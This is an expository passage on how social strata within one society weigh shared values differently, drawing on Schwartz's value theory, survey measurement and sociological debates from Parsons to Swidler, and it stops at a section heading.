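# Shared values, unequal emphasis: how social groups within one society weigh the same values differently

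## What does it mean for social groups to share values but weigh them differently?

People in the same society tend to hold much the same values. Most think it is good to help others, live in safety, make their own decisions and respect their family's customs. They still disagree because these values can conflict, and people differ over which should take priority. Those differences are partly related to age, education, income and occupation. For example, a retired bricklayer and a young graduate may both care about tradition and independence but choose differently when the two conflict. Psychologists have measured this pattern with questionnaires, and sociologists have tried to explain it by how people live. Philosophers ask whether there is a right way to weigh one value against another, a question that questionnaires cannot settle.

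In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found wide agreement, within and across nations, on which values matter most and which least, but large variation in how important people say each value is. Researchers, including Schwartz and Bardi by their own account, had long focused mainly on differences in values.

### Values, norms and strata

Schwartz and Bardi define a value as a desirable goal, "transsituational" and "varying in importance", that guides people's lives. "Transsituational" means that the goal applies across situations, so someone who values security does so at work, at the doctor's and in the polling booth. An attitude, by contrast, concerns one particular object or situation, and a mere preference does not include the idea that its object is worth wanting. The encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* counts a preference for fair over unfair rewards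 as a value, but not a preference for vanilla over chocolate ice cream. Unlike Schwartz, the article treats values as the criteria by which people choose their goals, not as goals themselves. This difference matters little for comparing groups, because under both definitions values are general and one value can outrank another.

Values vary in importance. Schwartz (2022) observes that people are seldom conscious of their values until an action has conflicting implications for two that they cherish. A value's emphasis, or weight, is how much it counts at such a moment.

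A norm is a rule about what is acceptable in a particular kind of situation. Norms make people feel obliged, whereas values attract or repel them. *Social Values and Norms* gives the example of the rule against killing, which people apply almost everywhere but many suspend for war or self-defence. Values often justify norms without settling their details, so two groups of parents can value children's safety equally but disagree about whether a nine-year-old may walk home alone.

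A stratum is a layer of society distinguished by education, income, occupation or status. Age groups are not strata in this sense, since everyone who lives long enough passes through them, but researchers compare them in the same way. A society has a shared pattern of values when most of its members endorse the same values in roughly the same order. The pattern depends on what members themselves hold, so a constitution or school motto is poor evidence of it. *Social Values and Norms* distinguishes the official values of an organisation or society from those its members share, and adds that the degree of consensus on shared values can vary.

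### Ten values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted the goals that people call important into ten basic values. He derived them from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, is needed because groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. The examples below paraphrase items from the European Social Survey, which has questioned representative national samples every two years since 2002.

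| Value | Goal | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Being rich; having others do as one says |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Showing one's abilities and winning admiration |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Having a good time |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Looking for adventure and taking risks |
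| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Making one's own decisions |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equal opportunities for everyone |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Loyalty to friends |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Following the customs of family or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Keeping to rules when nobody is watching |
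| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Living in secure surroundings |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so values in adjacent rows are neighbours, and security in the last row is next to power in the first. The closer two values are on the circle, the more easily one act can serve both. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives the example of a person who seeks personal success and by the same efforts gains authority over others, so achievement and power are compatible. The same pursuit of success tends to get in the way of helping people who need help, so achievement and benevolence conflict. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. People do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

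Two lines across the circle summarise the oppositions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. He also let researchers in 18 countries add values they thought his list had missed, and every addition behaved like one of the ten. The ten values overlap more than the list suggests. The research institute GESIS analysed German data from the 2012 round of the European Social Survey and found that power and achievement correlate at 0.98, so people who rate one highly nearly always rate the other highly too. Benevolence and universalism correlate at 0.83, while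 power and universalism correlate at −0.20. Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum, and a later version of his theory divides it into nineteen narrower values.

The circle implies that social groups that differ on one value will usually differ on others too. Schwartz tested this on more than 35,000 people in the survey's first round, who had been asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who gave priority to tradition and conformity agreed less, and those who gave priority to hedonism and universalism agreed more. So if a group puts unusual weight on self-direction, a researcher should expect it to put less on conformity and security.

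### From ratings to priorities

In the European Social Survey, an interviewer reads out 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and the respondent rates how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Researchers reverse the scale so that 6 means "very much like me", then average the two items that belong to each value (three for universalism). Older studies had people rank their values instead. Critics objected that ranking forces people to put one value above another even when the two matter equally, and ratings avoid that.

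Ratings also have a drawback, because some people give high marks to everything. GESIS therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting a person's average over all 21 items from each of their value scores. In an invented example with only three values, one respondent rates benevolence 6, security 5 and tradition 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of +1, 0 and −1, so their priorities are identical. Schwartz's reason for centring is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important each value is relative to its rivals.

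Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person who rates every value low may care less about values as guides to life, and that a high average can be a sign of what they call value-guidedness. On that view, centring removes a real difference between the two invented respondents. The rival explanation for a high average is a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. Borg and Bardi cite research on personality questionnaires in which the answers of people with little schooling showed the expected structure only after such a correction. This makes it hard to compare strata. If the habit of agreeing varies with education, raw scores will make it look like conviction, while centred scores will hide any real difference in conviction.

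Centring also affects how strongly values seem to conflict. A person's centred scores balance around zero, so a group that scores higher on one value must score lower on another. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi discuss, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality is −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones.

Responses to an older questionnaire by Schwartz give a rough idea of how rarely people reject a value outright. It asks them to rate single values from 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), or −1 if a value is opposed to their principles. None of the 327 British psychology students in one of Borg and Bardi's samples chose −1 for any value. Psychology students don't represent Britain as a whole, but Schwartz and Bardi note that people in general see values as desirable. They explain that the scale has seven positive ratings and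 only one negative because of the distinctions people drew in pretests.

### Five ways to differ while agreeing

When two groups endorse the same values, the most visible remaining difference is how they rank them. Suppose two couples each have a seventeen-year-old who wants to cross Europe alone by train. Both couples value safety and independence, but one refuses because it puts safety first, while the other buys the ticket because it gives priority to independence.

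People who rank two values in the same order can still weigh them differently. Two families may agree that their children's welfare comes before a parent's career but disagree about how far before. When a parent in each family is offered a promotion that would require the children to change schools mid-year, one family turns it down at once. The other accepts because the raise is large and the disruption looks small. Both families still put their children first, but they differ in how much career success it takes to make up for a given harm to the children.

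Adherence is how strongly and consistently people hold a value they endorse. Two colleagues may both rank honesty first, but one reports her own billing mistake even though it costs her a bonus, while the other reports his only when an audit is due. *Social Values and Norms* treats the strength of a value and the range of situations in which it applies as separate dimensions of its importance. A person can care strongly about honesty in one setting and be relaxed about it in another.

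People who share a value can also differ in its instantiation, the concrete act or case they have in mind as an example of it. Two brothers might agree completely that they must look after their mother in old age, but one pictures her moving into his spare room while the other pictures a good care home and a visit every Sunday. They would give identical answers if asked how important it is to care for family, yet each may think the other is shirking.

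People also differ in how they connect values. A father who works every Saturday may see the overtime as a form of love, because a good parent provides for the family. His neighbour sees overtime as time taken from the children. Both men value success at work and care for the family, but the father thinks the two support each other, while the neighbour thinks they compete. Such connections often depend on beliefs about how the world works, in this case about what children need most.

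Questionnaires detect some of these differences better than others. Differences in order and weight appear in centred ratings, but a one-point gap on a six-point scale does not measure how much of one good a respondent would give up for another. Adherence shows up in conduct and possibly in the averages that centring removes. Instantiation is hard to detect from a single rating. The survey's designers added notes to clarify many items, specifying, for example, that "secure surroundings" means surroundings that are in fact secure, not a feeling of safety. Even with these notes, an analyst cannot tell whether a respondent was thinking of burglary or eviction. Links between values can appear in correlations within a group, but not in a comparison of two groups' averages.

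### An identical ranking with opposite verdicts

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on weight alone. Groups A and B live in the same town, and both rank benevolence first, security second and tradition third. The town has money either for a hostel in its old square or for both patrols and restoring the square. Everyone agrees on how well each plan would serve each value, scored from 0 to 10.

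| | Benevolence | Security | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for group A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Weight for group B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Score of the hostel | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Score of patrols and restoration | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Each group multiplies a plan's scores by its own weights and adds up the results. For A, the hostel comes to 0.60 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 5.75, and the patrols come to 5.25. For B, the hostel comes to 4.65 and the patrols to 5.35. A therefore prefers the hostel and B the patrols, although both groups rank the three values in the same order and agree on every score.

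The differences between the plans show why the groups disagree. The hostel scores 3 points higher on benevolence, 4 points lower on security and 2 points lower on tradition. A group therefore prefers it when 3 times its weight on benevolence exceeds 4 times its weight on security plus 2 times its weight on tradition. These totals are 1.80 and 1.30 for A, which prefers the hostel, and 1.20 and 1.90 for B, which does not. If A's weights moved gradually towards B's, A's preference would change when its weight on benevolence had fallen to about 0.52, which would still be its largest weight by a wide margin.

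A shared ranking does settle some choices. If the hostel's scores rose to 5 on security and 4 on tradition, it would trail the patrols by only one point on each. Both groups rank benevolence first, so neither of those values can have a greater weight than benevolence. The two deficits would therefore lower the hostel's relative total by at most twice the benevolence weight, while its three-point lead on benevolence would raise it by three times that weight. Every group with this ranking would choose the hostel, whatever its exact weights. Researchers who find the same order of values in two strata therefore have grounds to predict agreement in lopsided cases like this one, but can infer little about close ones.

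The example simplifies real life in two ways. It gives each group one set of weights, but these are averages, and some members of A may well side with B. It also assumes that the two groups agree on the scores, which real neighbours might not. If A's members thought a hostel would improve safety because fewer people would sleep in doorways, the dispute would be about the links between values as well as their weights.

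### Berlin's thesis about values themselves

Adding weighted scores assumes that enough benevolence can make up for a loss of security. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, doubted that values can compensate for one another in this way. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he argues that values can clash between cultures, between groups within one culture, and inside a single person. Strict justice is an absolute value for some people, and in a particular case it may leave no room for mercy. Berlin thought that the idea of a world where all good things coexist was incoherent, so that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss".

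Berlin's value pluralism holds that there are many genuine values, that they often conflict even when no one has misunderstood them, and that none always takes priority over the rest. They may also be incommensurable, meaning that there is no "common currency" for fixing the relative importance of any two of them in the abstract. Berlin called the view he opposed monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, a monist believes that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

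Scholars disagree about how far Berlin took the idea that values are incommensurable. The encyclopedia describes a weak form of incommensurability, in which values have a fixed ranking but no numerical weights, and Berlin clearly rejected the fixed ranking. On a moderate reading, there is no single scale for comparing values, but people can still reach reasoned judgements case by case. On a radical reading, values cannot be compared at all, and people who must choose between them do so arbitrarily. The moderate reading fits everything Berlin wrote, although some of his more dramatic passages suggest the radical one.

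A social scientist can still assign weights to groups A and B. These weights describe how the groups choose, not how much benevolence is worth. But on the moderate reading, nobody should assume that the weights that suit the decision about the town square are also right for the next decision about the local school.

Berlin's thesis and the claim about social groups can therefore each be true without the other. If every resident of a town weighed benevolence, security and tradition in the same way, a survey would find no difference between its social groups. Berlin could still be right, because each resident would still face hard choices between mercy and justice and lose something either way.

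Suppose monism is true and happiness is the only thing good in itself. Social strata could still weigh security and self-direction very differently. A family with no savings may gain more happiness from a steady job than from an interesting one, while a family with savings may gain more from freedom. Or one group may be mistaken about what makes people happy. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, calls pluralism an interpretation of social diversity, but other interpretations are possible. A monist can attribute the disagreement between A and B to different circumstances or to a mistake. Berlin would allow that both groups may be responding to real goods that no arrangement of the square could fully secure together.

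## Does a society have one value system or several?

The invented groups A and B both put benevolence first but disagreed about the town square. A sociologist could say that they share one value system and weigh it differently, or that they have two systems that overlap. Sociologists argued for decades over which description fits real societies, and the argument had practical stakes. In his part on class culture in *Stratification, Social*, by Barber, Lipset and colleagues, Hyman Rodman pointed out that a belief in a separate culture of the poor could be used to justify changing that culture directly while leaving alone the bad schools and job prospects that may have produced it.

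### Common values as the source of order

Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist most closely associated with the idea of a single value system, began from a puzzle in Thomas Hobbes. If people pursue their own ends as efficiently as they can, force and fraud will often be efficient, so why do most people keep their contracts? Fear of the police can't fully explain it, because the police would also need someone to keep them in line. Parsons argued that members of a society learn common standards as they grow up, and so come to want to do much of what the society needs from them. In *The Social System* (1951), he defined general sociology as the study of how patterns of value become built into roles.

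A night nurse stays with a frightened patient after her shift ends, though nobody orders her to stay or would punish her for leaving. She has made the standards of her role her own, and the patient can count on her because both of them know what a good nurse does.

Parsons thought that common values also explain why people accept inequality. A society ranks its occupations by what it values, so most members see the ranking as legitimate. The sociologist Bernard Barber, writing in the same article as Rodman, cites surveys of occupational prestige from 24 countries, in which people ranked jobs in much the same order. American rankings had also changed little in forty years. But this is weaker support for Parsons than it seems, because a porter can report accurately that doctors rank above porters and still resent it. And if socialist Poland and the United States produce similar rankings, the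 distinctive values of each society can't explain most of the ranking. Barber concludes that the ranking depends mainly on how important a job is to any society, and that values account for smaller differences, such as the somewhat lower standing of business executives in Poland.

Robert Merton, who had studied with Parsons, accepted that Americans shared a goal but argued that sharing it caused disorder. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), he observed that American culture encourages everyone to get rich, while the approved ways of getting rich are open mainly to people who start with advantages. Most people still pursue wealth by approved means. Some keep the goal but break the rules, which Merton called innovation, like a clerk who embezzles after being passed over for years. Ritualists give up on success but keep following the rules, like an employee who is always punctual but expects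 no advancement. Others give up both the goal and the rules, as Merton thought vagrants and drug addicts had done, or rebel and try to replace both. The pressure to innovate is greatest among the poor because they share the goal but have fewer approved ways of reaching it.

Merton's theory fails if poor people don't want success. *Age Changes in Occupational Prestige* (Lounsbury, 1973) describes an early challenge by the sociologist Herbert Hyman, who found that people in higher classes had higher aspirations for education, income and occupation. Merton replied that his theory needed only a sizeable minority of the poor to adopt the goal. He thereby kept his explanation of crime but gave up much of the claim that everyone shares the goal.

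Hyman's finding can also be read another way. A cleaner's son who hopes to become an electrician has a lower goal than a surgeon's son who hopes to become a surgeon, but he wants to climb further. Lounsbury notes that a later researcher, Stephenson, gave roughly this explanation for the class gap, in which people at every level aim to move up from where they are.

### One order of preference, with variants

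In *Variations in Value Orientations* (1961), Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck argued that every society has to answer the same few questions, such as whether to look mainly to the past, the present or the future, and whether to live under nature's power, in harmony with it or as its master. Each question has only a few possible answers, and every society contains people who favour each of them. Societies differ in how they rank the answers. The answer a society ranks first is its dominant orientation, and the others are variants.

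Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck tested the idea in five neighbouring communities in the American Southwest: Navajo, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon, and a settlement of homesteaders from Texas. Interviewers described everyday situations and asked people to choose among responses. In one, a man had lost most of his livestock. Respondents could say that such things just happen, that he should have taken better precautions, or that he had failed to live in harmony with nature. Answers were consistent enough within each community, and different enough between communities, for the researchers to draw up a profile of each.

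The scheme also fits social classes. The studies Rodman reviews describe the American upper class as oriented to the past and concerned with lineage, the middle class as planning for the future, and poor families in Mexico, studied by the anthropologist Oscar Lewis, as living in the present. On Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's view, these could all be variants within one society, and a society needs its variants. For example, a town that prizes ambition still depends on people who are content to stay and run the football club.

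Rodman warns against using such descriptions to characterize a whole class. Suppose that 25 per cent of lower-class adults and 15 per cent of middle-class adults are authoritarian. ("Lower class" was the standard term at the time.) The difference may be statistically significant, but a reader who concludes that authoritarianism is a lower-class trait is wrong about the 75 per cent of lower-class adults who are not authoritarian.

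A weakness of Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's theory is that no variant can count against it, because it predicts every answer will be found in every society. The theory would be undermined if a community's preferences followed no regular order. It would also be harder to defend if two large groups in a society ranked the answers in opposite ways, because "dominant" would then mean only that one group was bigger or more powerful.

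### The value stretch

Rodman thought that those who believed all classes share the same values and those who believed each class has its own were both partly right. In his view, each class holds a range of values. These ranges overlap in a common core, but at the extremes some classes, particularly the poorest, hold values that others lack.

Rodman's explanation of the wider range of values among the poor, set out in *The Lower-Class Value Stretch* (1963), starts like Merton's with people who can't reach the goals their society holds up. Merton's innovators respond by changing their methods, whereas Rodman's poor adjust their values. In a passage that Lounsbury quotes, the poorer person, "without abandoning the general values of the society, develops an alternative set of values". Such people still think a high income and a good education desirable, but they come to tolerate lesser success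 and eventually to think well of it, which spares them constant frustration.

Rodman studied an example in the Caribbean, where more than half of all births in some areas took place outside marriage. Some scholars held that the poor still regarded this as deviant, which implied a common value that most people failed to live up to. Others questioned whether the majority's behaviour could be called a departure from its own norms. Rodman argued that poor people could prefer marriage and also regard a stable union without it as a decent way to live.

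He added that people with a stretched range are less committed to each level of it. In the terms used here, value stretch concerns both adherence and which values people endorse. Someone who would be happy with either of two outcomes has less reason to make sacrifices for the better one.

To see how the theories differ, suppose researchers ask parents how much schooling they hope their child will get and what is the least they would be pleased with.

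| | Hoped for | Least that would please | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off parent | 16 years | 15 years | 1 year |
| Poorer parent, if values are common | 16 years | 15 years | 1 year |
| Poorer parent, if each class has its own values | 13 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| Poorer parent, if values stretch | 16 years | 12 years | 4 years |

A single survey question can't distinguish between these theories. If values stretch, the classes will give similar answers about what they hope for but different answers about what would be good enough. Researchers on both sides could therefore collect honest evidence for their views and never persuade each other.

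### Testing the stretch

Several studies from the 1960s separated young people's values from their views of their opportunities. Caro, whose 1966 study Lounsbury summarises, questioned boys in their second-to-last year of high school and found that working-class boys were more flexible in their values than middle-class boys and saw their opportunities differently. *Two Conflicting Themes* (1969) distinguished what adolescents wished for from what they expected. They tended to wish for things beyond the limits they knew they faced, but their expectations matched the chances they saw for themselves. Looking only at expectations would therefore make the classes appear to have different values, even though a boy can expect to drive a lorry without valuing that work.

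Lounsbury asked children aged five to fourteen what job they thought they would have, what job they would really like, what the best job they could reasonably expect was, and what the best job anybody could have was. She scored the answers on a scale of occupational status. If working-class children had stretched their values, their answers to the last question should rank as high as those of middle-class children, even if they expected less for themselves. If their whole set of values had shifted downwards, those answers should rank lower too. She found clear differences by age, and the effects of class, age and sex depended on one another. She took this as support for the idea that children adjust their aspirations to the responses they meet as they grow up, though girls and boys seemed to meet different responses. However, she compared children of different ages rather than following the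 same children as they grew. Also, a child who says that being president is the best job in the world may only be reporting what everyone knows, as the porter does when he ranks doctors above himself.

In the 1970s researchers began to measure the range directly. L. Richard Della Fave distinguished the level of success people prefer, the level they expect and the lowest level they would tolerate. A stretch would appear as an unusually wide gap between the preferred level and the lowest tolerable one. Rodman and Patricia Voydanoff asked parents what range of outcomes they would accept for their children, and reported a wider range among lower-class parents, as Rodman had predicted. Overall, the tests gave mixed support for the hypothesis.

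One problem with Rodman's theory is that it includes both tolerating something and valuing it, which are different. A mother who says she could live with her son leaving school at sixteen may think it a good outcome, or she may regret it but have prepared herself for it. In the second case her values have not stretched. To show that they had, a researcher would have to find her recommending the lesser outcome, or taking pride in it, when a better one was within reach.

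Hiday and Polgar (1978) studied a different kind of goal, family size, in *Parity, Family Size Preference and the "Value Stretch"*. They surveyed women in poor areas of New York twice and found that the number of children a woman already had affected how many she preferred to have. Rodman described this kind of adjustment, in which preferences move towards circumstances. But all the women lived in poor areas, so the result can't show that poor women adjust more than rich women, who may also come to prefer the number of children they have.

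Small, a sociologist of urban poverty, recalls that critics repeatedly accused the earlier scholars of "blaming the victims", because their work seemed to imply that people would stop being poor if they changed their culture. Many young researchers avoided the subject as a result. The charge does not fit Rodman's theory, in which deprivation comes first and values adapt to it.

### Whose values the institutions teach

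In *Class Inequality and Political Order* (1971), the British sociologist Frank Parkin distinguished three value systems by their social source. Schools, churches, newspapers and the state teach the dominant system, which presents existing inequalities as fair, or at least as a hierarchy that able people can climb. In the subordinate system, which develops in working-class neighbourhoods, people make the best of their position without endorsing inequality or trying to abolish it. Mass working-class parties teach the radical system, which rejects the class order altogether.

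Parkin regarded the subordinate system as a negotiated version of the dominant one, in which working people modify the official values to suit their lives, much as the poor stretch them in Rodman's account. He used this to explain why a factory worker may agree with a survey interviewer that strikes harm the country, yet vote for one at his own plant. The worker answers the general question in terms of the dominant system, which supplies most of the language in which people discuss the country as a whole, but draws on the subordinate system when deciding about his own plant. Parkin's theory therefore predicts that class differences will be small on abstract questions and larger on concrete ones. If the differences were the same on both, there would be little reason to believe in two systems.

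Michael Mann had reported this pattern a year earlier. *The Social Cohesion of Liberal Democracy* (1970) used published surveys from Britain and the United States to test whether citizens agreed on the values that were supposed to hold their societies together, and found that they mostly did not. Working-class people departed from the dominant values more on questions about everyday life, or questions that vaguely set ordinary people against the rich and powerful, than on questions about abstract political philosophy. Their answers were also less consistent with one another than those of middle-class people.

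Mann concluded that liberal democracies hold together partly because most working-class people lack a consistent set of values that would justify opposition. In his view, only people who share in power need a worked-out view of how society should run. He called the attitude of many workers pragmatic acceptance, meaning that they comply because they see no realistic alternative. He distinguished this from normative acceptance, in which people comply because they think the arrangement is right.

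Mann's review counts against the claim that a stable society needs agreement on political values, but it counts less strongly against the idea that people share basic values. Many of the questions it covered concerned class, opportunity and political power, and people can disagree about those while agreeing that honesty and kindness matter. Mann's findings are therefore compatible with the wide agreement Schwartz and Bardi found about which values come first. Parsons could cite that agreement in his favor, but he would still have to show that it maintains social order.

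The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci had offered a different explanation of why workers comply. In notebooks written in prison in the 1920s and 1930s, he argued that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force, because it gets other classes to see its view of the world as common sense. He called this hegemony. He thought the consent was incomplete, because a worker could inherit a view that he expressed mostly in words while acting with his fellow workers in ways that implied a different one.

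Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner thought that Marxists influenced by Gramsci had ended up surprisingly close to Parsons. Both explained order by beliefs that reached every class, and differed mainly over whether to approve. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the three sociologists argued that such beliefs had mattered most to the dominant class. Christian teaching on marriage helped medieval landowners get their children to marry and inherit in ways that kept estates together. Peasants were never taught it as thoroughly, and lords had other ways of getting them to work. In modern capitalism, people work mainly because they need the wages.

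On this account, a society can have a dominant ideology that most of its members barely accept. If it is right, obedience should weaken when people can afford to disobey, for instance when strike pay or unemployment benefit is generous, whatever they believe. It explains less well why the night nurse does more than her wages require. Turner, at least, did not consider the case against Parsons settled. Eleven years later, he defended Parsons in a preface to a new edition of *The Social System*.

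Thio (1974), in *American Success Ideology and Coerced Conformity*, gave another reason to doubt the evidence for agreement. Poorer Americans who professed high ambitions might be responding to a veiled threat, because people who lack ambition risk being thought lazy and worthless. If he was right, a survey that finds the same success goals in every class may partly measure what respondents think they had better say. Surveys can't answer the moral question of whether a consensus produced this way could bind anyone.

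### Order without common motives

The anthropologist Anthony Wallace (1961) denied that a society needs common motives. He called the belief that a society would fall apart without them one of the "most hoary assumptions" of his field, and traced it through writers as different as the sociologist Émile Durkheim and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. He thought the anthropologist Margaret Mead had gone furthest, by treating a mixed culture such as that of the United States as almost harmful to mental health in itself.

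Wallace argued instead that societies organise diversity and need not reproduce uniformity. People can cooperate if each can predict what the others will do. A bus passenger wants to get to the dentist, and the driver wants to pay his rent. The passenger pays, the driver stops at the right corner, and neither has to know what the other cares about. On this view, the different weights that groups A and B give to the same values do not threaten the town if each group knows roughly how the other will behave.

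Wallace's argument works best where people meet briefly and the terms are clear. A bus company can check whether a driver followed the route. A hospital can't easily check how patiently a nurse sat with a patient at night, and there it matters a good deal whether the two want the same thing. Wallace can accept this and still hold that a whole society need not depend on people wanting the same thing in the way a hospital ward does.

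Swidler (1986), in *Culture in Action*, raised a different objection to the common-values theory. In her summary, Parsons treated values as an "unmoved mover" that explains what people do and needs no explanation itself. Swidler argued that knowing what people want does little to explain how they act. Poor young Americans said in repeated surveys that they valued education and intended to go to college. Scholars who believed in a common culture took this to show that class differences in behaviour came from lack of opportunity. Swidler thought culture might still play a part, because people with the same aspirations can differ in the habits and skills with which they organise their lives. A young man from a slum, asked why he had not followed a middle-class path to success, might well answer "Who, me?", meaning that he couldn't picture himself living that life, even if he wanted it.

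Swidler compares culture to a tool kit of habits, skills, stories and styles. People use it to build "strategies of action", lasting ways of organising life such as relying on a network of relatives or selling one's skills on the market. A young man skilled at reading signs of loyalty and threat on his street will do better with a strategy built on his friends than with one that depends on job interviews. He may then put the group before his own advancement, even though he has nothing against advancement.

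If values steer action, as the theory of common values holds, people should keep their goals and find new methods when circumstances change. Swidler argues that culture supplies the tools for action, so people should keep their methods and drift towards new goals. Her main example is Max Weber's account of Protestantism. Early Calvinists anxiously examined their conduct for signs that God had saved them. Many of their descendants lost the doctrine but kept the method of anxious self-examination, which they directed at the new goals of worldly success or psychological health.

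This historical example is suggestive, but it isn't a test, since a critic could answer that self-discipline had become a value in its own right. Swidler also makes an exception for what she calls unsettled periods, when a religious or political movement is teaching people a new way of life and explicit doctrine does govern what they do. For example, members of a new sect may share their property because their beliefs require it.

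Swidler also writes that people come to value the ends for which their cultural equipment suits them. If so, strata with different equipment will come to weigh values differently, and a values questionnaire should detect the difference. But her theory changes the explanation for unequal emphasis. On her view, the young man's emphasis on loyalty results from the life he has learned to lead, rather than causing it.

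Some sociologists would go further and give up the concept of values. Martin, in *On the Other Side of Values*, argues that his colleagues use it in a deeply incoherent way. In theory they treat values as abstract, shared principles of what people should do, but they support this with data about concrete matters. The worker who condemned strikes on the doorstep and then voted for one illustrates the problem. If researchers count both answers as the worker's values, how much consensus they find will depend on which question they ask.

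### A culture that nobody has in mind

Schwartz had long used the average values of national samples to compare cultures. But individuals within a country differ from one another far more than the national averages do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a culture consists of values its members share. In 2014 he proposed dropping that idea and treating a society's culture as a latent system of values, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from its effects. In his view, the system exists in institutions and practices, such as how schools grade pupils, what the law punishes and what advertisements promise, and no one person holds all of it. People feel it as outside pressure and respond according to their own temperament and experience.

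Schwartz compared the members of a society to the items in a test to explain how researchers could measure a society's culture by questioning individuals. In a vocabulary test of forty words, any one word is a poor guide to a person's vocabulary, since someone may know "oboe" only because her sister plays one. Over forty words such accidents tend to cancel out, so the total score is a good guide. Similarly, a person's values reflect the culture a little and the person's own history a great deal, but in the average of a large sample the personal histories cancel out and the influence of the culture remains.

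A standard formula from test theory shows how much averaging improves reliability. If *r* is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from the culture, the average over *n* people has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where 1 is a perfect measurement. When *r* is only 0.05, one person's answers have a reliability of 0.05, the average of twenty people has a reliability of 0.51, and the average of a thousand has a reliability of 0.98. Schwartz can therefore measure a culture precisely even if two randomly chosen members agree about very little.

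The formula assumes that once the influence of the culture is removed, one person's answers are unrelated to another's. Differences between strata violate that assumption. Suppose that, after centring, university graduates score −0.4 on tradition and everyone else scores +0.2. In a country where 30 per cent are graduates, the average is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02. Surveying more people will not make the gap cancel out. If the proportion of graduates rises to half, the average falls to −0.10, although neither group's score has changed and institutions' values may not have changed either.

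A test that is half vocabulary and half arithmetic can produce a highly reliable total score that still mixes two abilities. Test designers detect this by checking whether the items form clusters after accounting for the total. Researchers who treat differences between social strata as noise without making the equivalent check are assuming that there is one culture, which is the point in dispute.

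Schwartz can reasonably defend using an average, because he wanted to compare whole societies and an average can serve that purpose even if it hides groups within them. He could also argue that the strata live under the same institutions and feel the same pressure from different positions. If so, a change in the schools or the law should move all the strata in the same direction from their different starting points, which can be tested.

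His decision to locate culture in institutions is harder to defend as neutral. Parkin would say the major institutions express the dominant value system, so a researcher who infers a society's culture from them will find that system and treat the subordinate one as individual variation. But trade unions, chapels and working men's clubs are institutions too, and whether a researcher finds one culture or several may depend on whether the study includes them.

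## How far do strata differ in the values they put first?

Graduates and manual workers rank the ten basic values in largely the same order, so the argument over whether a society has one value system or several matters less than it otherwise would. Most nations share a rough order of values, and the average scores of different strata usually differ only slightly. The gaps are larger between people at opposite ends of a society, and they tend to be larger for excitement and tradition than for kindness.

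### An order that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi compared three sets of samples. The first covered adults in 13 nations, with samples ranging from 170 people in Jerusalem to 3,120 in Finland, chosen to represent their country or region at least roughly. The second covered about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and the third about 19,000 college students in 54. Everyone rated single values, such as honesty and wealth, on the scale from −1 to 7.

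Among the adults, benevolence came first, and self-direction and universalism tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed, and power came last. Teachers gave almost the same order. So did students, except that they ranked achievement fourth.

An average order could hide large differences between samples, so Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten scores with the average scores of the other samples in its set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell in exactly the same pattern. The correlation was at least 0.80 in 83 per cent of all the samples. Among the 13 adult samples, it ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans.

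The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, which put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. A poorly suited questionnaire may explain some of this, since in six samples, mostly from Africa, the answers did not separate several of the ten values from one another. But the African samples agreed closely among themselves, with average correlations above 0.90, which careless answers would not have produced. Schwartz and Bardi concluded that putting conformity first is a real alternative ordering of values.

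A correlation of 0.80 indicates less agreement than it seems to. The weights of the invented groups A and B, which disagreed about the town square, correlate at 0.88, so the two groups would comfortably pass Schwartz and Bardi's test. Correlation measures whether two profiles have the same shape but not how steep they are, and the groups disagreed over the hostel and the patrols because their profiles differed in steepness.

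In a real example from Schwartz and Bardi, the average value profiles of teachers and students correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers give more weight to security, conformity, tradition and universalism, and students to self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement. Both groups are well educated, so this is closer to a comparison of ages than of strata. Still, it shows that two groups can rank values in much the same order and differ in how much weight they give to most of them.

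### Most of the variation lies within countries

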